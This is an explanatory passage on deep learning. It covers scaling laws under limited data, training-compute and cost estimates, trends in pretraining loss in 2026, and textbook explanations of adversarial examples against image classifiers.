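A developer with no new text can still build a larger model. In the loss formula, extra parameters shrink only the model-size term, so the loss cannot fall below the data term. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this strategy could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off.

The developer can also train the model on the same text more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for about four epochs on the same text is nearly as useful as training on the same number of new tokens. Further epochs help less and less.

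The first repeats work well because gradient descent makes only a small correction for each batch, so one pass leaves much of the text's structure unlearned. On the second pass, most corrections still teach the network patterns that also hold in other text. After many passes, the network has nearly memorised the documents, and the remaining corrections mostly teach it details specific to them. Learning these details can make its predictions on new text worse, which is called overfitting.

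Bryant and Liu give the two effects separate terms in their scaling law. They write D for the number of different examples and T for the number the network sees in training, counting repeats. The loss then depends on the sum

a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

The term with T measures undertraining, and every extra epoch reduces it. Overfitting is measured by the term with D, which grows with model size but doesn't change when data is repeated. Any fixed data set therefore has a best model size, beyond which adding parameters worsens performance even with unlimited compute. When Bryant and Liu trained small networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. Their law also predicted the results of larger runs better than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 tests.

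Qin and colleagues keep the original loss formula but change what counts as data. They replace D in the data term with D + ηD′, where D is now the amount of fresh text and D′ the number of extra tokens derived from it by repetition or paraphrasing. The token effectiveness function, η, gives the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (just as good):

η = (R\*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R\*))

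Here r is D′/D, which for repetition is the number of extra epochs. However often the developer repeats the text, the repeats never help more than fresh text R\* times the size of the original would. Muennighoff's law is the special case in which R\* is the same for every model. Qin and colleagues found that R\* falls as models grow and as the amount of text per parameter rises, and that a constant R\* predicted the results of held-out runs about 40% less accurately.

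Take a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per parameter. The published constants give an R\* of about 4. The second pass through the text is then worth 88% as much as the same amount of new text, the third 69%, the fourth 54% and the tenth only 12%. The formula predicts a loss of 2.71 after one pass, 2.36 after endless repetition and 2.02 with unlimited fresh text. Those three values mark out the regimes that Qin and colleagues describe:

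- Between 2.71 and 2.36, training is compute-bound. More passes through the same text still lower the loss.
- Between 2.36 and 2.02, it is data-bound. Repetition has nothing more to give, and only new text helps.
- At 2.02, it is model-bound, and only a larger model can do better.

The compute-bound range shrinks as models grow. For a model with 70 billion parameters and the same 20 tokens per parameter, the constants put R\* at about 0.6, so repeating the text endlessly would add less than an equal amount of fresh text. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters at that ratio, and fewer for larger ones. These are long extrapolations from small models. To test the law, they fitted it to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. This gives the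 law some support, but 70 billion parameters is more than 100 times the size of their largest model.

The original formula assumes that model size and data act independently. Videau and colleagues had already found this to be only roughly right, and it also fails when text is repeated. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens and found that having less text hurt large models more than small ones. This is because large models can do more with plentiful text.

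### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a developer has a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text so that they had enough compute to train models far too large for it. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model with 10 million parameters, but theirs had between 150 million and 1.4 billion.

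The standard approach of adding epochs and parameters soon stopped working. With too many epochs, the loss on new text began to rise, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75. Muennighoff's law does not account for such a rise, because his team left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely, solved this problem. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. Developers usually set the decay strength to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. The loss then fell steadily with model size, following the formula 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. When Xu and colleagues trained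 a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, stronger weight decay also cut the loss, from 3.88 to 3.42.

According to that formula, no single network could get below 3.43, whatever its size, but Kim and colleagues did so with an ensemble of just three networks of 300 million parameters each. They trained the networks on the same text, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and averaged their predictions. Earlier theoretical work suggests that ensembles help because, when several features of the data would each give the right answer, a single network tends to learn just one, and different networks learn different ones. The ensemble also improved when each network was allowed to overfit slightly, with about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay that suited a network on its own.

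The predicted loss was 3.17 if both the size and the number of networks grew without limit. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss, and 2.29 times as much to match regularisation alone. These figures are extrapolations to infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard approach would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

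That gain takes much more compute. Together, the five networks have 700 times as many parameters as the 10-million-parameter model that would normally suit this much text. If each network went through the text 16 times, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies, training all five took about 11,000 times as much computation as training the small model for one pass.

An ensemble also takes more computation to use, since every member has to process every input. Distillation, in which a new network learns from the output of trained ones, avoids most of this extra computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks generate text, mixed it with the real text and trained one new 300-million-parameter network on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best network of that size trained on real text alone. The single network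 therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

The methods also improved test scores. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average across three sets of simple science and common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues then continued pretraining an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies that used only 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model given the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

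It is less clear how much of this would carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, but Microsoft's training set is nearly 20,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues' models also had very little text per parameter, the condition in which repetition is most valuable under Qin and colleagues' law. Commercial developers often use far more text, as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, to keep their models small. Distillation looks more promising for them than repetition because the final model stays small.

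Xu and colleagues obtained a smaller gain on top of strong weight decay by training each model on both normal text and copies with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised passages. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

### Choosing better text

Developers can also choose their text more carefully. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, according to Epoch AI, but much of that text is of little use for training. Better filtering lets a model learn more from each token.

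Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the value of better data with that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public text collection, then trained models using combinations of recipes and collections from different years. The oldest were the GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Among the newest were the OLMo-2 recipe and Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection drawn from the whole web. The makers of such collections may train a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

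Because the models had learned from different text, their losses were not comparable. Patel and Han instead scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP of training compute, improvements in data since 2019 raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and improvements in models as much as 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

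Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure. Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four million times the compute used in the experiment.

They also suspect that filtering helps large models less. Large models have more capacity to absorb poor text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. The choice of tests may also have exaggerated the effect of better data, since a filter designed to raise test scores tends to select text that helps with such questions. The factor of 12 is good evidence that data quality matters a great deal for small models, but it should not be applied to the largest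 ones.

### Synthetic text

Filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Patel and Han therefore see the value of synthetic data, or training examples produced by a model, as the crucial open question. If such data adds little, they expect pretraining to lose its main source of progress. They did not test synthetic data themselves, but they note that AI companies use it widely.

A model that paraphrases a document can present the same facts as a list of questions or a table, which gives another model more ways to learn them. But the paraphrasing model cannot reliably supply facts missing from both the document and its own training data. This matters most for rare cases. For example, if no available text describes a particular beetle, paraphrasing will not produce a correct description of it.

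Synthetic text can still help a network learn more from limited data. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter network, had it generate text, and trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new network did better, even though the process added no outside information. They think it works like a hidden ensemble, because the new network combines what the first one learned with what it learns from its own random start. Including the original text was essential. Other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models, a problem known as model collapse.

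Paraphrased text has greatly sped up training in several experiments. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rewriting web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and a 2025 study in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it 5 to 10 times faster. But a model that reaches a given loss sooner may not reach a lower loss in the end, which is what matters when text runs out.

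Qin and colleagues also measured that limit, with less favourable results. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write up to 16 paraphrases of each document. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants imply that paraphrases are worth up to about 35 fresh copies of the text for a 30-million-parameter model, compared with 14 for plain repetition. For a 600-million-parameter model, paraphrases are worth only 0.7 copies, compared with 4 for repetition. Extrapolating further, they expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more with large training sets. This may be partly because the paraphrasing model was weak, since a large network probably has little to learn from a small one's wording, but they did not test a stronger one.

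Synthetic text is not currently necessary for pretraining. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 only on human-generated material, though its 30 trillion tokens are well below the estimated stock of human text.

The case for synthetic data is strongest in mathematics and programming, which Villalobos and colleagues identified in 2024 as the areas where it had reliably improved models. In both, a developer can generate many attempts and keep only those that pass a check, such as running a program or verifying a proof. The check adds information the model did not have about which of its attempts were right. Most other kinds of writing, such as history or news, have no comparable automatic check, so fluent mistakes can end up in the training set.

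## How much computation training takes and what it costs

Repeating text, training ensembles and generating synthetic text all get more out of scarce data by using more computation, and training already uses a lot. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and the largest known training run since then took about 850 times as many.

### The 6ND rule

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute, C, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

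C ≈ 6ND

Training takes six operations per parameter per token because each of its three steps does one multiplication and one addition for every weight.

- **Making the prediction.** The network multiplies the weight by the number coming in and adds the result to the unit's running total.
- **Finding the weight's gradient.** Backpropagation multiplies the error at the unit's output by the number that came in through that weight, then adds the result to a total for the batch.
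- **Passing the error back.** Backpropagation multiplies the same output error by the weight and adds the result to the error of the unit one layer below.

The four-pixel classifier has no layer below its single unit, so it skips the third step and needs only about four operations per weight. In a deep network, nearly all weights need all three steps. Updating each weight takes a few more operations, but this happens only once per batch, which can contain millions of tokens.

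For Chinchilla, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Epoch AI lists.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones, so it seriously underestimates the computation for very long passages. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N has to be the number in use. The rule also doesn't suit convolutional image classifiers, which apply each weight at many positions in a picture and so perform far more than six operations per weight for each image.

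### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. They use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. They put the price of a chip at $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

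At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. Training Chinchilla would take 660,000 chip-hours, which is 75 years on one chip or four weeks on a thousand. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.3 million. The ends of the two ranges give costs of $0.7 million and $3.3 million. These estimates are for repeating the run on rented chips, and they exclude the cost of training the more than 400 smaller models that Hoffmann and colleagues used to decide how large Chinchilla should be.

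Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and each success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. An operation costs more in this stage because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, each operation costs two and a half times as much as at 25%.

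### Dividing a budget between model size and data

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. The best compromise is the combination of N and D that minimizes the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, within that budget.

Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and therefore cuts the tokens by about 1%. The model-size term shrinks by about α% of its value, while the data term grows by about β% of its value. If the first change is bigger, the larger model is worth it. If the second is bigger, the developer should have gone the other way. The loss is lowest where the two cancel:

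α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N shows how the best choice changes with the budget:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants as α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives exponents of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens. Both should therefore grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.3 times as large on about 3.1 times as much text.

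For Chinchilla's budget, these constants give an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the real model. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. Relying on those alone would have led them to build a model less than half the size of Chinchilla.

Developers who overtrain use a much smaller model and much more text than the optimum, which at first raises the loss only slightly. With the re-estimated constants, a 35-billion-parameter model trained with Chinchilla's compute would have a loss about 0.005 higher than Chinchilla's. To match Chinchilla's loss, the developer would have to train the smaller model on about 3.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter, which takes 30% more compute than Chinchilla did.

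The half-sized model saves computation when people use it. Answering a user requires only the prediction step, at 2N FLOP per token, so the model needs half as much computation for every token it reads or writes. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 billion tokens a day reaches in under a month. A smaller model also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because much of that compute goes to generating attempts.

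There is a limit to how far a developer can shrink the model and still match Chinchilla's loss. At 7 billion parameters, the model-size term alone is 0.18, more than Chinchilla's two terms combined, so no amount of training text would be enough.

### Why each further gain costs more

When a developer divides every compute budget optimally, both avoidable terms of the loss shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the re-estimated constants, the exponent is −0.178. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times as much compute. The table starts from Chinchilla's budget and uses the same chip speed, 25% utilisation and $2 an hour.

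| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Cost | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | $1.3 million | 0.156 |
| 2.9 × 10^25 | 540 billion | 8.9 trillion | $64 million | 0.078 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 | 3.9 trillion | 59 trillion | $3.1 billion | 0.039 |

The first halving costs an extra $63 million. The second costs an extra $3.1 billion and lowers the loss by only half as much. The last row extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the constants, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's work on equally good fits suggests that its compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But under any formula of this type, each halving costs many times more than the one before.

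Developers still pay for such small reductions because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Lowering the loss by 0.078 raises the probability of the correct next token by about 8%, but it makes a correct sequence of 100 tokens about 2,400 times as probable.

### The largest training runs

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Bigger runs have probably taken place since, but the companies with the strongest models rarely publish their compute. If the trend continued, the record would have risen about tenfold between Grok 4's release and December 2026.

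Under Denain and Wu's assumptions for pretraining, Grok 4's compute would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. They assumed a low range of utilisation because the H800 has slower memory and connections than the H100, which has the same peak speed. A developer with better chips would therefore spend closer to $0.6 billion, unless a large part of the run was reinforcement learning.

The LessWrong forum user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that outsiders usually estimate the largest training runs last three to four months. The largest known AI data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. In three and a half months at 25% utilisation, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, three times the total used to train Grok 4. A run ten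 times the size of Grok 4's would need several such sites, faster but less precise arithmetic, or much more time.

The final training run is only a small part of a developer's spending. Before it starts, the developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

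| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are estimates, because Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of each final run from its FLOP. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, as jobs fail and chips sit idle between them.

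If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a company that learns this from its rivals should be able to build a similar model for much less. It should also spend a larger share of its money on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

These figures exclude the cost of serving users, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute between training and serving. The 6ND rule can still be used to estimate when serving has taken more computation than training. Training takes 6N operations per token and serving takes 2N, so the totals are equal once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens. In dollars, serving could overtake training sooner, because chips are usually less fully used when a model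 generates answers.

### Less compute for the same result

The largest training runs have become more expensive, even though the compute needed for any given result has fallen. Patel and Han measured gains from better data and better models between 2019 and 2025 that together cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of about 44, or almost half each year.

At that rate, a result that cost $1.3 million would cost about $100,000 four years later, even if chips didn't get cheaper. But the rate comes from runs more than 50,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so it may not hold at this scale.

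The price of using a model has fallen much faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and smaller models contribute to this drop as well as better training, so it does not measure training efficiency.

Developers have mostly used these savings to train better models rather than to spend less. If Patel and Han's rate held for the largest runs, fivefold growth in compute would have the same effect as roughly ninefold growth without better methods. Matching last year's best model is therefore getting cheaper, even though the cost of staying in the lead is rising.

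### The pretraining losses of 2026

The scaling formula predicts that progress in pretraining should slow down. If compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the model's avoidable loss shrinks by about 25% a year, and each year's reduction is smaller than the last. OpenAI's financial losses have recently grown.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models in November 2026 as log-perplexity, another name for the average cross-entropy loss per token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The probability that a model typically gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. The losses are much lower than Chinchilla's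 because OpenAI tested its models on computer code, which is more predictable than prose.

Most of this improvement came late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. The loss then fell with GPT-5.3 and its successors.

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, calculated their roughly sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the 13 published models, with the break between them in February 2026. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

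Part of the pattern could come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a higher loss per token. If the chart does not correct for the change, it would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more sudden.

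Another suspicion is that newer models have trained on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested a related point on 19 models with public parameters. Losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material rose and fell together, so OpenAI's choice of code is less likely to have created the acceleration.

If the acceleration was real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then apply those delayed improvements and return to larger training runs, for which it had plenty of unused compute. By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and the pretraining for GPT-6.2, enough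 time for another large run.

Under the scaling formula, this could produce a steep fall. A developer that skipped two years of fivefold annual growth and then caught up would use 25 times as much compute in its next run. With the re-estimated constants, that alone would cut the avoidable loss by 44%. The rate after February 2026 would then be temporary, since a company can make up a two-year delay only once.

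AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR found Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz also reports METR's finding that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR measured the abilities of Anthropic's finished models, so this is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's pretraining.

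Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4, 2026. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company used its own test data and units. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

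This difference supports gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's sharp break. The explanation does not cover Anthropic, whose loss may also have fallen faster even though it had no similar pause to make up for. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. Such a chart would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods and data, but neither company has published one.

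Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The best models have improved by about 16.6 points a year on this index, so the 22-point gap is more than a year of progress.

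Among Ivanov's 19 models, those with the same pretraining loss still improved by 6.9 points a year on the index, about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open models. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%. Conversely, Techkoll reports that METR found no break in two capability indices to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, and that this ability can improve while the pretraining loss stays the same.

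## Why a slightly changed input can fool a classifier

More data and computing power lower a network's average error, but the network can still fail on inputs chosen to deceive it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered this while searching for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They altered a varied set of photographs until AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich". The typical change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

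Random noise is far less effective at fooling a classifier than deliberately chosen changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but chosen to deceive the network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" speculated that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, which make up a vanishingly small share of the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Random testing would then almost never find an adversarial example, even though there was one very close to nearly every image.

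### Many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results.

Take a single unit that looks at a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose half of its weights are 0.02 and half are −0.02, and that its weighted sum for a photograph of a cat is 1. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.73 for "cat". An attacker may move each number by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The most damaging choice is to lower every number that has a positive weight and raise every number that has a negative one. Each move lowers the sum by only about 0.0006, but together they lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

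ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = 0.0314 × 61.44 = 1.93

The weighted sum falls from 1 to −0.93, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.28. If the attacker moved each number up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the sum would typically shift by only 0.03.

The attack is more effective when a classifier has more inputs. The trained four-pixel classifier's absolute weights added up to about 1.3, so the same ε would shift its sum by 0.04 and lower its probability of "bright top" only from 0.68 to 0.67. In general, n inputs with an average absolute weight of m allow a shift of up to εmn. Developers usually give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but the possible shift still grows as √n.

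A deep network is often close to linear over small changes to its input, though it is not linear as a whole. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a network built from it consists of linear pieces. Developers favour such functions because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that this near-linearity also makes networks easy to fool.

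### Two standard attacks

Their explanation suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and sign reduces each pixel's gradient to its direction, +1 or −1.

1. Run the image through the network and calculate the loss for the correct label.
2. Use backpropagation to find out whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the loss.
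3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

The attack does not require the gradients of the weights, so it takes four of the six operations per weight in a training step, or about two thirds of the computation.

This method produced the well-known panda image, with an ε of 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues used a larger ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which stay readable because nearly every pixel is either black or white. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

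Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes an input in small steps that increase the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test of a defence.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
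3. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

With ε = 0.1, for example, a pixel that started at 0.9 and has reached 0.77 goes back to 0.8.

An attack with 20 steps takes about 20 times as much computation as the fast gradient sign method. The most intensive attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on digits took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points, or 2,000 gradient calculations per image. Attackers can avoid repeating this computation for each image by training a generator that produces the changes directly.

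The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8/255, the network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under the 20-step attack.

### How much near-linearity explains

The gap between 56.1% and 45.8% shows that the network is not exactly linear within the perturbation bound. If it were, one step would do as much damage as 20. Mądry and colleagues also found changes that fooled the network while pointing partly against the original gradient, which could not happen in a linear classifier. Networks they trained only on one-step examples with a large ε had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

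Radial basis function (RBF) networks are less linear, and their confidence falls as inputs get further from the patterns learned in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested a small RBF network on altered digits, it still misclassified 55.4% of them, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. RBF networks were not a practical defence, however, because they generalise poorly and attempts to train deeper ones that could resist attack failed.

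There is now also a proof for networks that have learned nothing. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks with random weights and two possible answers, decided by whether the output is above or below zero. They showed three things about a typical network of this kind:

- Its output is not far from zero.
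- The output changes at a substantial rate as the input moves along the gradient.
- That rate stays nearly the same close to the input.

One short step along the gradient therefore takes the output past zero and changes the answer. For an input x with d values, the step must be about ‖x‖/√d long, where ‖x‖ is the input's straight-line length. With 3,072 values, 1/√d is about 1.8%, although the theorem also includes a constant that depends on the network's design.

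A proof about networks with random weights implies that small input changes can flip a network's answer without any flaw in its training data. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which exclude standard ReLU. It does not establish why small changes fool trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

A more recent proposal is that superposition causes this vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) showed that changing a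 toy network's superposition changes its robustness, and that changing its robustness changes its superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, the paper showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability.

### Errors close to almost every point

Another explanation is geometric. In spaces with many dimensions, even a tiny region of errors can lie close to almost every point.

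Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the problem with an artificial task. They trained a network to classify points by which of two spheres they were on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from their starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

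They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

Here n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the distance limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Doubling it would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

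When inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, a small change can fool a classifier because nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to its equator, wherever one draws it. The inputs it misclassifies are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

Similar theorems cover other shapes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes one that treats images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. With enough dimensions, a tiny average change per pixel can move most points in any region that fills less than half the cube to the region's edge.

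These theorems probably do not describe photographs, which are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, treated this as an open question and developed a way to measure the effect in real image collections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere theorem alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. People also sometimes misidentify photographs, so if the limit applied to photographs, changes too small to notice should fool people too.

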